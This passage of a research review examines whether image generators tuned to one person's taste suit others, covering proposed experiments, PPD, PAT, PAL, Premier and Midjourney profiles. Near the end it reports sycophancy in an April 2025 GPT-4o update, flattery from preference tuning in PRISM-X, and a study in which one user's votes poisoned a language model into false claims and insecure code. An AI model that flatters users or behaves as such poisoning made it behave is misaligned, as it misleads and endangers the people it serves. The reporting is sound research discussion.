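| Images optimised for | Score |
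|---|---|
| The person judging | 1065 |
| Other participants | 1038 |
| Nothing (original images) | 1016 |
| HPSv3 | 959 |
| Q-Align, a general quality scorer | 922 |

Images made for a person scored 49 points higher than the originals, and images made for other people scored 22 points higher, so about 45% of the benefit carried over to people with different recorded preferences. If these are Elo points on the usual scale, as they appear to be, people would prefer images made for them to the originals about 57% of the time, and images made for others about 53% of the time.

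This is the best available hint of what the colleague could expect, but it doesn't come from generators tuned by single people. The images were optimised using a shared preference model, which may have improved everybody's images in general ways. The comparison with HPSv3 doesn't show how much of the 22 points came from such improvements, because optimising for HPSv3 made images worse than not optimising them at all. A better control would use the same preference model with everyone's tastes averaged.

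### How to run the missing experiment

In a direct test, several people would each tune a generator, and then all of them would judge every model without knowing who had tuned it. Everyone should use the same method, training prompts and number of labels. The prompts should leave room for taste, with no written rules for success. A current generator would also be better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose mistakes would inflate the apparent transfer.

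The experiment needs two controls, the untuned generator and a population-tuned model. The population-tuned model should be trained with the same method and total number of labels as a model tuned by one person, but with labels from many people. It would have an unfair advantage with any judge whose own labels helped train it. To avoid this, the researchers could split the trainers into two halves, tune one pooled model on each half, and show each judge images from the model tuned on the other half.

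Each person judges two images for a new prompt, one from a tuned model and one from the untuned generator, shown in random order. Both images should start from the same fresh noise, because saved noise could reflect someone's taste. Judges may still recognise their own style, and the illustrator would surely notice a run of grey pictures. Waiting a few weeks between tuning and judging would make people less likely to choose an image just because it came from their own model.

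The table below shows invented results for four people, A to D. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the tuned model to the untuned one, so 50% means no improvement.

| Model tuned by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **70%** | 60% | 55% | 43% |
| B | 62% | **68%** | 57% | 55% |
| C | 56% | 59% | **66%** | 55% |
| D | 46% | 55% | 57% | **72%** |
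| Many people | 62% | 63% | 60% | 59% |

The figures in bold are for people judging their own models, and they average 69%. The other 12 individual figures average 55%, so some of what a model learns from one person does carry over to others. But the population-tuned model averages 61%, so people would on average do better with it than with a model tuned by another individual. This suggests that the 55% reflects mainly shared preferences. The trainers gain a further eight points from using their own models instead of the population-tuned one, because their own models also fit their individual tastes.

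We estimate that a recipient gets about a quarter of the trainer's gain. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, the trainer's win rate of 69% corresponds to an improvement of 0.50 standard deviations, and the recipient's 55% corresponds to 0.13. The ratio of these improvements is an estimate of ρ for the images the generator makes, rather than for a fixed set of photographs.

Although the averages don't show it, A and D each like the other's model less than the untuned one (43% and 46%), which suggests that their tastes are partly opposed. A and B, by contrast, could exchange models and still be fairly happy.

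The comparison between 69% and 55% is also fair because every judge rated every model. Some people will prefer tuned images no matter who tuned them, and some training runs will go better than others. These differences cancel out because each judge and each model counts equally in both averages.

If people liked their own models no more than anyone else's, they might share nearly all their tastes, or tuning might have failed to pick up the tastes they don't share. To tell these explanations apart, everyone should also judge the same set of about 100 image pairs from the untuned generator. If people disagreed on many of those pairs and each gave the same answers when asked again, the tuning would have missed real differences in taste.

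### How many people it would take

The invented 14-point gap between a person's own model and other people's models is probably too large. The Elo scores above imply a gap of about four points. Bai and colleagues measured win rates of 63% for personal steering, 58.5% for their reproduction of the system by Dang and colleagues, and 55.7% for adding a description of the user's taste to the prompt. If half of each gain over 50% carried over to other people, and human judges agreed with GPT-5.5, the gap would be between three and seven points.

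A standard calculation gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level:

people ≈ 7.85 × (τ² + 0.5/n) / δ²

Here δ is the average gap, τ is how much the true gap varies between people (as a standard deviation), and n is the number of comparisons each person makes for their own model, with another n spread over everyone else's. If τ is 10 points, the formula gives these numbers:

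| Average gap | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 points | 63 | 48 | 36 |
| 4 points | 99 | 74 | 56 |

The smallest figures are slightly too low, because the formula is less accurate for small groups. As in the theory of Barreto and colleagues, extra judgements from the same people help only up to a point. Raising the number of comparisons per judge from 100 to 400 reduces the number of people needed by only a quarter.

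A study with about 50 people and 100 comparisons of each kind therefore looks sensible. Each person would make 300 comparisons, including 100 for the population-tuned model. This would take about 45 minutes at the pace of the professional designers in the study by Peng and colleagues, who took about nine seconds per pair. Labelling for HERO takes about five minutes per prompt. The main requirement would be computing time for 50 separate tuning runs.

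Researchers could check the result with a permutation test, which *Diffusion Priors for Lightweight Personalized Image Generation* uses to test whether generated images fit users' preferences. They would repeatedly shuffle the record of who tuned which model and count how often a shuffled record gave a gap at least as large as the true one. With four people there are only 24 possible orders, so the p-value cannot fall below about 4%, but this limit is negligible with 50 people.

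Fifty people would still not be enough to show which pairs could share a model, because each judge would make only about two comparisons for each of the other models, far too few to reveal a clash like the one between A and D. Measuring one judge's win rate for one model to within about five points takes around 400 comparisons, or an hour of that judge's time. A follow-up could focus on a few pairs whose choices on the common set were especially similar or different.

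## Models trained on many users and fitted to a new one

Most developers of personalised generators train one model on many users' choices instead of tuning a separate model for each person. This is meant to teach the model how tastes differ. They then use a few choices from a new person to estimate that person's taste.

A small example shows how this differs from reusing the illustrator's model for the colleague. Suppose a shared model scores images on how well the hands are drawn and how muted the colours are. Many users' choices have shown that nearly everyone gives hands a weight of 2, while weights for muted colours are spread around zero. The illustrator's colour weight is 1.5 and the colleague's is −1. Image A scores 0.2 higher than image B on hands and 0.4 higher on mutedness. For the illustrator, the overall score difference is 2 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 1, which means a 73% chance of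 picking A. For the colleague, it is 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 = 0, or an even chance. The illustrator's weights would wrongly predict 73% for the colleague too, while the average weights would predict 60%. A few of the colleague's own choices would then move the colour weight from zero towards −1.

In this scheme, earlier users provide only a starting point and a set of ways in which tastes vary, so success with a new user is evidence of few-shot adaptation. Some systems do not fit the model to new users. For example, one method in *PRISM-X* (2026), a paper on language models, gives every user absent from training the same generic embedding.

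### From four preference pairs to an embedding

Researchers often compare later systems with PPD, the generator built by Dang and colleagues. A new user supplies four preference pairs with their prompts. A vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision, describes the images, explains how the two in each pair differ, and writes a profile of the user. PPD uses the model's internal state at the end of the profile, a long list of numbers, as the user embedding.

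The embedding enters the generator, Stable Cascade, through cross-attention, the mechanism that lets a picture draw on the prompt while the noise is being removed. Next to each layer that attends to the prompt, the team added one that attends to the embedding, and the generator sums the two:

output = attention(image, prompt) + attention(image, user embedding)

Training applies Diffusion-DPO to Pick-a-Pic and changes only the added layers. Each preference pair comes with the embedding of the user who judged it, so the model can satisfy both a user who prefers the grey picture and one who prefers the garish one. ID numbers would also tell users apart, but the model would not have learned a new user's number.

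Dang and colleagues tested PPD on 277 users who were in the training data and 192 who weren't, with new prompts for both groups. GPT-4o, the judge, preferred PPD's image to one from the untuned Stable Cascade in 83% of comparisons for seen users, 78% for unseen users and 81% overall. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, 76%, with no explanation in the text. But each user had only one test prompt, so the 78% has a standard error of about three points and is compatible with 76%. The gap between seen and unseen users could also be due to chance.

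Much of the gain may be general quality. The untuned generator is an easy opponent, because almost any training on Pick-a-Pic should improve it. According to Dang and colleagues, they also chose a key training setting by its PickScore, which measures average taste. For real users, they compared PPD with ordinary Diffusion-DPO only through sample images. They do give scores for three simulated users, each of which was an automatic scorer:

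| Simulated user | Untuned | Diffusion-DPO, no user information | PPD | Separate model for this user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt (CLIP) | 31.97 | 32.48 | 32.66 | 32.96 |
| Aesthetics predictor | 5.33 | 5.46 | 5.92 | 6.42 |
| HPSv2 | 23.87 | 25.96 | 27.51 | 28.61 |

Tuning without any user information achieved 74%, 22% and 57% of PPD's gain for the three "users". Each of them always follows one rule, so they probably differ more clearly than real people do. For real people, tuning without user information may therefore achieve a larger share of the gain.

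The team could have measured that share directly, because they sometimes blanked out the embedding during training, so the model also works without one. Comparing images made with and without a newcomer's embedding would show what the four preference pairs added, but the team doesn't report this comparison.

### Can a model stand in for the user?

The win rates also depend on the judge. Dang and colleagues report that their judge matched real users' choices 83% of the time when given four examples from each user. (The main paper names the judge as GPT-4o, but the supplement names it as GPT-4o-mini.) Other teams found much lower accuracy. In *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models* (Mo, Ba and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ten human experts studied users' past choices and predicted which image each user had preferred in 200 test cases. Claude was right 48.0% of the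 time, no better than chance, and the experts 57.6%. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o was also near chance on Pick-a-Pic.

Part of the difference arises because Dang and colleagues showed the judge each pair twice, in both orders, and dropped the pair if the verdict changed. Suppose each verdict is right 69% of the time, independently of the other. The two verdicts would then differ on 43% of pairs, and the judge would be right on 83% of the rest. If the judge also tends to pick whichever image comes first, its accuracy on all pairs could be below 69%.

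They treated the comparisons between generators the same way, so the 78% win rate covers only pairs on which the judge was consistent. If the judge had also contradicted itself on 43% of those pairs, and we counted them as ties, the win rate would fall to 66%.

A judge's random errors pull a win rate towards 50%. If a judge matches users on 58% of pairs, and its errors don't depend on which generator made the image, then even a generator that every user preferred would win only 58% of comparisons. A 78% win rate therefore means that the judge is much more accurate on these images or its errors favour the tuned model. The second is plausible because the judge and the generator apparently used the same four examples. An image that closely imitated those examples could win even if the user now wanted something different.

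### Fifty weights for each person

PAT, the steering system by Bai and colleagues, represents a person more simply. The team started with about 512 visual attributes, such as art styles, colour palettes and moods, and had a vision-language model mark which ones appeared in each of 50,000 images. They compressed these labels into 50 dimensions, using a network that learns to reconstruct the full list from a shorter one. They then trained a scorer that takes a prompt and an image and returns 50 scores. A user's reward is a weighted sum of those scores:

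r_u = (G + b_u) · s(prompt, image)

This is the earlier split into population preference and private taste, written in terms of weights. Training fits both parts to the recorded choices, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared deviations in b_u. The weights for a user with few recorded choices therefore stay close to G, and those for a user with many can move further away.

The team tried several versions on 50 held-out choices from each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users:

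| Version | Held-out choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Shared weights, original scorer | 65.9% |
| Shared weights, scorer refined on the users' choices | 69.5% |
| Personal weights, original scorer | 74.7% |
| Personal weights, refined scorer | 77.1% |

Refining the scorer adds two to four points, less than personal weights do. The full system predicted 75.3% correctly with 20 dimensions instead of 50, and using 100 was no better than using 50. A few dozen dimensions apparently cover most of the differences detectable in these data.

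The held-out choices in this test come from the same 631 users whose training choices helped to fit G and refine the scorer. The 77.1% therefore doesn't show how well PAT would work for a new user. Testing that would require fitting the shared parts without some of the users, then adding those users with a few choices each.

The two main figures allow a rough estimate of how much one user could gain from another's weights. By the Gaussian formula, 69.5% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.58 with a user's choices, and 77.1% to 0.75. If both models were perfect, choosing images by the shared weights would give a user about 76% of the gain from personal weights, and choosing them by another user's weights would give about 58%. By the same figures, two users would agree on about 61% of pairs, close to the 62.4% that Peng and colleagues measured among designers.

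The generated images don't quite fit this estimate. If most of the personal reward is shared taste, steering by it should also raise general quality scores, but it barely changed them. On four older scorers, PAT's images beat the unsteered ones in 45.4% to 52.0% of comparisons. This may be because Stable Diffusion 3.5, which made the images, already satisfies most shared preferences, so steering could improve only the personal part. It may also be that the older scorers can't detect the improvement, or that steering exploited flaws in PAT's own scorer.

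PAT's 63.0% win rate is also less likely to come from general improvement, because Bai and colleagues told the judge, GPT-5.5, to ignore image quality and consider only the user's favourite subjects and styles. But they don't report how often GPT-5.5 matched users' real choices.

### Prototypes, and how many people it takes to learn them

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a mixture of a few typical tastes, called prototypes. One version places images and prototypes in the same space. A user's ideal point is a weighted average of the K prototypes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and the closer an image is to that point, the more the user should like it. Training on many users fixes the space and the prototypes, so the system only has to fit the K weights for a new user.

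The team tested PAL on text summaries, using two groups of simulated users, one preferring long summaries and the other short ones. After seeing ten choices from each new user, PAL correctly predicted 91.6% of new users' further choices, compared with 92.8% for users in the training data. A rival method that treats every new user as an average user scored about 91% on known users but only 55% on new ones. The task strongly favours PAL, because PAL only has to work out which group a new user belongs to.

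Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the extra error for new users compared with the best possible shared model. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with their scaling of the problem, it is

√((D² + D·K²)/N) + √(K/m)

where D is the length of the list of numbers that represents an image, N is the number of training users and m is the number of choices from the newcomer. The second term shows the benefit of prototypes. The number of choices a newcomer must supply grows with K, which may be two or three, rather than with D, which may be a thousand.

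The first term depends on how many people the developer has already learned from, and more choices from the newcomer don't reduce it. Barreto and colleagues found something similar: extra judgements can't replace extra raters. With D = 1,024, K = 2 and 5,000 users, about as many as in Pick-a-Pic, the first term is 14.5, although the loss can't exceed 1. The guarantee becomes informative only with well over a million users. PAL evidently needs far fewer in practice, at least on easy tasks, so the formula is more useful for seeing which quantities matter than for planning a study.

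The proof assumes a simple linear space and randomly drawn pairs. In practice, as the team acknowledges, PAL can't describe a new user whose taste lies outside every mixture of the prototypes. For example, if the prototypes differ only in colour, no mixture of them fits someone who cares mainly about composition.

### Other ways to place a newcomer

*PIPE*, by Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, combines elements of these designs. It treats a user's reward as a weighted sum of the rewards of several base user types, fits the weights to the user's preference pairs, and feeds the weights to the generator SDXL through added attention layers. PIPE won 66.2% of comparisons with untuned SDXL and 63.2% with PPD. If win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and both comparisons used the same base model and judge, PPD would beat untuned SDXL only 53% of the time. That estimate and the 58.5% that Bai and colleagues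 found for their reproduction of PPD suggest that PPD's original 78% depends heavily on its base model and judge.

*Premier* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) learns an embedding for each of 1,000 training users from 40 to 80 images that the user liked. The images come from a dataset introduced in *PrefGen* (2025). Premier then builds a new user's embedding as a mixture of those 1,000, using eight images the new user liked to find the mixture. With fewer than eight images, this works clearly better than learning an embedding from scratch, but with many more, learning from scratch scores higher.

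At first, Premier learned only generic preferences and produced similar images for everyone. The full system adds a penalty when different users' embeddings change the generator in similar ways. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well images fit a user, the untuned generator scored 0.40, Premier without the penalty 0.45, and the full system 0.69. If the version without the penalty learned only generic preferences, about a fifth of Premier's gain was general improvement.

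A separate LoRA trained for each test user on the same eight images scored 0.71, slightly more than Premier, but it followed prompts less faithfully and in one example drew two aeroplanes instead of three. A separate model can therefore fit a user's taste about as well as one trained on many users. Another person using that user's LoRA would probably notice the weaker prompt-following as well as the unfamiliar taste.

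All these scores come from an automatic judge, introduced with *ViPer* (2024), that rates a new image based on images the user has liked and disliked. Mo and colleagues tested this judge on real Pick-a-Pic choices and found it was right only 55.2% of the time. It may do better on Premier's data, where it gave users' real favourites an average score of 0.89. In a separate study, 40 people also preferred Premier's images, but they were judging on behalf of other users after seeing those users' favourites.

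ViPer collects comments instead of choices. A user describes what they like and dislike about a set of images, and a language model turns the comments into lists of visual attributes that steer Stable Diffusion. A colleague could read the illustrator's lists and delete "muted colours", an edit that is hardly possible with an embedding. But Stable Diffusion can't follow an attribute it never learned, and its text encoder accepts only 77 tokens (words or pieces of words).

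Mo and colleagues use ten "preference tokens", lists of numbers shared by all users but activated to different degrees by each user's history. A new user who liked dramatic skies and silhouettes had nearly the same activation pattern as a training user with similar taste. Given eight past choices from each of 70 test users, the system correctly predicted 61.7% of choices between a liked and a disliked image, compared with 57.7% for PickScore. Removing the tokens reduced accuracy only slightly, from 37.5% to 35.7%, in a harder task with one liked and three disliked images.

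### Swapping in someone else's profile

PPD has had extra training and also receives the user's profile, so comparing it with an untuned generator combines the two effects. Researchers can separate them by giving the same trained model another user's profile.

As an invented example, suppose PPD wins 78% of comparisons with a user's own profile and 70% with a stranger's. Of the 28 points above 50%, 20 would remain with the wrong profile and eight would depend on having the right one. Testing an average or blank profile would show how much of that eight-point gap comes from the right profile helping and how much from the wrong one hurting. If PPD won 74% with such a profile, each would account for four points. With real numbers, one could also answer the colleague's question, because the colleague would be using a stranger's profile.

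Patron, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs*, ran a version of this test on REBECA, a system that *Diffusion Priors for Lightweight Personalized Image Generation* also presents. They used about 193,000 ratings that 210 people gave to Flickr photographs. In REBECA, a small diffusion model takes a user's ID and a desired rating and produces a numerical summary of an image, which a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns into a picture. They also trained a "verifier" on the same ratings to estimate how likely each person is to like an image.

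They then ran a permutation test. REBECA made 30 images for each user, and they compared the median verifier score across users with the medians from 1,000 random shuffles of the images among users.

The true median was nearly five standard deviations above the shuffled medians. Shuffling would have changed nothing if REBECA had simply made attractive images for everyone, so this is strong evidence that the images differ in ways that fit the verifier's model of each user. It doesn't show that the difference is large. With 210 users, shuffled medians vary little, so even a modest personal effect could be many standard deviations from chance.

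The verifier learned from the same ratings as the generator, so it may share the generator's mistakes about a person. REBECA also needs a learned ID for each user, and its paper lists new users with little history as a limitation.

Patron and colleagues trained a separate LoRA on each person's photographs and a single LoRA on everyone's. As measured by the verifier, the personal LoRAs fitted their owners only modestly better than the shared one. This resembles the comparison between a trainer's own generator and a population-tuned one, but it used ratings of existing photographs, and no person judged the results.

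*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* remains the study with people as judges. Images optimised for other participants kept about 45% of the benefit. Neither Dang and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues report a profile swap for generated images. Testing this with PAT would only require steering with another user's b_u, or with G alone, and having the same judge evaluate the results.

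### Does Pick-a-Pic contain enough individual taste?

PPD, PAT and the preference tokens were all trained on Pick-a-Pic, and researchers disagree about whether its users differ enough to teach a model personal taste. Chen and colleagues conclude that Pick-a-Pic and similar datasets "may not be heterogeneous", because PAL did better than PickScore even with a single prototype, which gives every user the same taste. They blame strict instructions to raters and the large share of data from a few users. Lee and colleagues, who built PIGReward, also doubt that the dataset varies enough.

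To show what PAL could do when users' tastes differed more clearly, Chen and colleagues put colour filters on some Pick-a-Pic images and artificially made one group of users prefer red tones and the other blue. PAL then correctly predicted up to 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model that fitted one taste to all users.

But beating PickScore with a single prototype only shows that PickScore was not the best possible shared model. There may still have been individual preferences left to learn. The criticism about instructions also applies more to ImageReward's trained annotators than to Pick-a-Pic's users, who judged images for their own prompts.

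The eight-point gain from personal weights in PAT is the best evidence that image preferences differ between people, and the preference tokens' four-point lead over PickScore also supports this. PPD's embeddings also help identify who made a set of choices. However, PAT's 631 users were the most active in the training data, and a user's held-out pairs may share prompts with that user's training pairs. PAT's scores also depend on the prompt, so a user's weights may partly reflect what that person likes to request, such as anime portraits, rather than how they like it to look.

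Researchers could test both explanations without generating any images. They would hold out whole prompts instead of single pairs and predict each user's choices with the weights of another user who types similar prompts. If accuracy fell well below that of the shared weights, the personal weights would reflect real differences in taste. Until someone does this, Pick-a-Pic probably contains some differences in personal taste, at least among heavy users, but the eight points may overstate them.

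### Other users as neighbours or as contrast

Most of these systems use other people's choices as evidence about a new user. *CoPL* (2025) does this for language models with collaborative filtering, the method shops use to recommend what similar customers bought. *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies a related idea to image editing, using a graph of users to learn each person's preferences.

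C-BPO, a method for language models from *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), does nearly the opposite. It uses the target user's data as positive examples and draws negative ones from other people's data, so that the model learns what sets the user apart. Treating all of the other people's data as negative would teach the model that the user dislikes whatever they like, including things the user likes too. C-BPO therefore treats that data as unlabelled, a mixture of things the user would like and things they wouldn't, and subtracts an estimate of the part the user would like.

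A calculation with invented numbers shows how the correction works. Suppose 90% of the illustrator's favourite pictures are muted, compared with 55% of other people's favourites, and the illustrator would like half of those other pictures too. If the liked half resembles the illustrator's own favourites, the share of muted pictures in the other half is

(0.55 − 0.5 × 0.90) / 0.5 = 0.20

Without the correction, the model would compare 90% with 55% and count many muted pictures as dislikes. The correction lowers the 55% to 20%, which makes the preference for muted colours clearer. Normal hands are equally common in both sets of favourites, so the model learns nothing about them from the comparison.

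A personal module trained mainly on contrasts would hold mostly the illustrator's private taste, so shared preferences would have to come from the base model. The colleague might therefore benefit more from an adapter trained on the illustrator's choices alone, which would also contain the dislike of six-fingered hands. This is an inference from how the method works, and the effect might be small if the base model already draws hands well.

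Premier combines the two approaches. It builds a new user's embedding from other users' embeddings, and its penalty uses those same users as a contrast. Removing the contrast lowered its score from 0.69 to 0.45. When Wang and colleagues kept the contrast but trained on 100 users instead of 1,000, the score fell by a similar amount, from 0.70 to 0.50 on a smaller group of test users.

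## Deployed systems in which some people's feedback shapes what others get

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, lets customers add another customer's code to a prompt to get pictures that suit the other customer's taste. This is the closest everyday equivalent to the illustrator giving the colleague a tuned model. Other products use one person's preferences to shape another's images less openly. A company may pool its users' votes to train one model for everybody, or apply a stored profile to someone who has only borrowed the account.

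### Profiles that users share

A user builds a Midjourney profile by repeatedly picking the better of two images. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, the original feature needed at least 200 ratings or likes. The minimum fell to 40 with the release of Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*. The company expects a profile to be fairly stable by 200 ratings but to improve noticeably by 2,000.

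Each profile has a short code. Midjourney's *Personalization* explains that in Version 6, adding "--p" to a prompt applies the user's own profile, and adding someone else's code after it applies that person's profile instead. A separate setting, from 0 to 1,000, controls how strongly the profile affects the picture. *Introducing Personalization*, from Midjourney's sister service for anime-style images, niji・journey, encourages people to share codes with friends. Users can also combine profiles. niji・journey's *Introducing personalization on mobile!* (2025) illustrates this with pictures of cats drinking tea in a café, made with each of two codes and then with both.

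The codes change as people rate more images, but older codes still give older versions of the style, so a recipient gets the trainer's taste as it was when the code was created. The same is true of moodboards, which are collections of pictures that define a style without any ranking. According to Midjourney's *Moodboards*, codes from a moodboard keep working after its owner deletes it, so the owner can't withdraw the style from people who already have the code.

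Midjourney doesn't appear to have published how a profile changes the generator. According to Midjourney's *Using the Website*, profiles built for Version 7 also work with Version 8.2. This suggests that the company stores them separately from any one model's weights. In that respect, they resemble the user embeddings described earlier more than HERO's tuned generators.

Midjourney doesn't seem to have published any figures on how well profiles work either, so the evidence comes from users' accounts. gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, rated 5,445 pairs of images for an early version of the feature. The profile visibly reduced the standard "Midjourney look", with its many colours and single centred figures, but ratings after about the first 400 added very little. gwern blamed the choice of pairs. If a user prefers an abstract painting to a photograph of a swimsuit model, the choice doesn't show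 whether the subject, the medium or the colours decided it. Many other choices were too easy to predict. By gwern's calculation, a choice that the system could predict with 95% confidence carries less than a third as much information as a 50/50 choice.

Another user replied that a profile built from about 2,000 mostly poor image pairs had somehow captured a personal liking for narrative detail. Both people judged their own profiles, so their accounts show at most that one person's preferences carry over from one prompt to another. Both posted their profile codes, which any Midjourney customer could have tried, but neither reported what other people thought of the results.

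The number of people who use a code wouldn't show how well it suits them. Suppose 10,000 people copy a famous artist's code and 500 still use it a month later, while 200 people copy an unknown user's code and 150 still use it. The artist's code has more users, but only 5% of the people who copied it kept it, compared with 75% for the other. Even these percentages would overstate how well a profile suits people in general, because most people who copied a code would have chosen it after seeing sample pictures they liked. That choice reflects their own taste, which makes it closer to few-shot adaptation than to transfer across people. A fair test would assign codes at random.

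People also exchange LoRA adapters on public model-sharing sites, where download counts have the same weakness. The adapters are a less direct example, since most were trained to reproduce a style or subject from pictures rather than on anyone's judgements.

Clear labels would help recipients of either kind. Midjourney adds the code to the prompt and lets users list every image they made with a given profile, so they can trace an unexpected style to its source. But the colleague can't tell from a string of letters and digits whose taste it represents. A better label would give the trainer's name or pseudonym, the number of ratings and the kind of pictures rated, since a profile built on portraits may not suit someone who wants landscapes.

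### Merchants who choose for shoppers

In online retail, one person's choice of generated images can decide what many others see. *Sell It Before You Make It* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. A merchant types a description of a garment, and a diffusion model produces several candidate images. The merchant picks the best ones and puts the garments they show on sale. Production begins only if enough customers order, and otherwise the merchant can refund them.

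The team trained a reward model and a generator on choices by 54,995 users, mostly merchants, who saw five images at a time. Both models take the merchant's features as input, such as product style and price level. In one example, two stores entered the same description of a dress, and one got a minimalist design with bell sleeves while the other got a luxurious one with sequins. Each design matched the store's earlier choices. Because the system describes merchants by their features, two stores with identical features would presumably get similar images even if their owners had different tastes.

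On Alibaba's data, the reward model ranked a chosen image above a rejected one 95.6% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the best general scorer. Lin and colleagues attribute the size of this gap to the quality of Alibaba's images, which already match the description and look good, so personal taste decides more of the choices. That would fit the earlier prediction that shared preferences matter less as generators improve. But some of the gap must come from the general scorers not having been trained on Alibaba's images. On Pick-a-Pic, the dataset PickScore was trained on, the personalised model led PickScore by only 2.2 points (76.4% to 74.2%).

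The generator's results also suggest that most of the benefit came from pooled preferences. The team scored images with their own personalised reward model:

| Generator | Score on Alibaba's data |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untuned | 13.44 |
| Tuned with DPO, no information about the merchant | 25.03 |
| Full personalised system | 26.44 |

Tuning without any information about the merchant achieved 89% of the full system's improvement. The remaining 11% isn't all due to personalization, because the full system also learned from whole groups of candidates instead of pairs.

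Among real shoppers in the same stores, AI-generated items had a 17.81% higher click-through rate than human-designed items in search and a 13.35% higher one in recommendations. Their conversion rate, the share of visits that led to a purchase, was 17.27% higher. These comparisons don't show what personalisation contributed, because no AI-generated items were made without it. Lin and colleagues attribute the higher rates to more attractive product pictures and a design process that takes days instead of months. Eight fashion experts, who didn't know which images were AI-generated, rated the AI images slightly lower than the human-designed ones (1.67 against 1.77 out of 2).

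The shoppers gave the generator no feedback, so they received what the merchants chose. Unlike the illustrator, merchants want to pick what other people will buy, and they learn from orders when they have guessed wrong. Success here is therefore weak evidence that someone's private taste would suit strangers.

### Votes that change the model for everyone

Midjourney also uses people's ratings to help train the model that all its users share. In *Version 8.2*, its 2026 announcement of a new model, the company thanked users for rating images "to make this possible". People who have never rated an image therefore get pictures shaped partly by other users' ratings.

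Some people rate far more than others. gwern found it easy to reach the day's list of top raters, which suggests that a small group supplied many of the ratings. Suppose 990 users each give the minimum of 40 ratings and ten users each give 5,445, as gwern did. Those ten would supply 58% of all the ratings. If Midjourney counted at most 200 ratings per person when training the common model, their share would fall to 5%, and they could still use all their ratings for their own profiles. Midjourney hasn't said whether it has such a limit.

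A limit on each person's influence doesn't help when nearly everybody's votes are misleading in the same way. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company thinks the votes probably amplified the problem but hasn't measured how much. It completed the rollout on 25 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and began reversing it three days later.

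Pooling votes averages out private tastes but keeps whatever people share, including a liking for praise. More raters would only have measured that liking more precisely. OpenAI's tests on a small number of users missed the fault because those users liked the model too. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive results. It has since added tests for flattery to its launch process.

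*PRISM-X* provides experimental evidence of the same effect. The researchers collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,500 people, and two years later 530 of them returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary model, the second received a description of the user, the third was tuned on everyone's pooled ratings, and the fourth also had an embedding learned from the user's own ratings. People preferred both tuned models to the other two, but the one with personal embeddings was only marginally better than the pooled one. Tuning also made the models wordier and more flattering.

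This experiment also had real users compare personal and pooled tuning, which the image studies did not do. The difference may be small partly because people's preferences changed during the two-year gap. The pooled model could also adapt somewhat without knowing the user, because people with different preferences tend to ask different questions.

An image can win a quick comparison but disappoint later, roughly as flattery can in text. gwern described having to resist choosing the glossy, unoriginal picture, especially late in a long rating session. If other raters give in to that temptation, a shared model trained on their votes will drift towards that look, and recipients will see it in every picture. A developer could check for this by letting people use a new model for several weeks before asking whether they still prefer it to the old one. No published test seems to have done this for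 image models tuned on pooled votes.

Users can also use votes to damage a model deliberately. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers could lastingly change a language model for everyone. The altered models made false claims and wrote insecure code, but their general abilities barely changed, so standard benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

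The researchers tested small open models with simulated feedback, not a live product. A few hundred hostile votes made up a much larger share of the training data than they would in a service with millions of users. The smaller share may protect such a service less than expected, because in other research that Hillel and colleagues cite, the number of harmful examples mattered more than their share.

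The result probably applies to image generators in principle. One of the two training methods that Hillel and colleagues tested, direct preference optimisation, is the basis of Diffusion-DPO, and a company could use Diffusion-DPO on unfiltered votes in the same way. Nobody seems to have tested whether one user can change an image model for everyone, or how many votes it would take. A user with strong preferences who votes often might do it unintentionally.

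Limiting the number of votes per person would reduce both risks, although an attacker could open several accounts. Developers would also need to look for unusual voting patterns and compare each new model with the previous one on prompts where the results should not have changed. Keeping the earlier model ready, as OpenAI did, limits how long a mistake lasts.

### When the profile belongs to someone else

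A profile can also affect someone who didn't ask for it. Midjourney has a setting that automatically adds the user's profile to every prompt. If the illustrator turns it on and a family member borrows the account, the family member will get muted pictures without knowing why.

The borrower's own feedback can then distort the profile. Suppose the illustrator and the colleague, whose weights for muted colours were 1.5 and −1, share an account and the illustrator gives 80% of the feedback. A system that treats them as one person would learn a weight of roughly 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1. It would underestimate how much the illustrator likes muted colours, and it would give the colleague muted pictures instead of bright ones. The average user's weight of zero would suit the colleague better.

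Whether a system should use a profile when it is unsure who is typing depends on how much a wrong guess worsens the results. In the invented experiment, the win rate was 69% for a person's own model, 55% for someone else's and 61% for the population-tuned one. At those rates, the owner's profile gives better results on average than the population-tuned model if there is at least a 43% chance that the owner is typing. A developer might still prefer a higher threshold, because some pairs of people have opposite tastes.

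A system needs a fallback for users it can't identify. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built one into P-RLHF, the method behind the personal embeddings in *PRISM-X*. In the simplest form of P-RLHF, each user's embedding is a generic part plus a personal adjustment, much like the weights in PAT.

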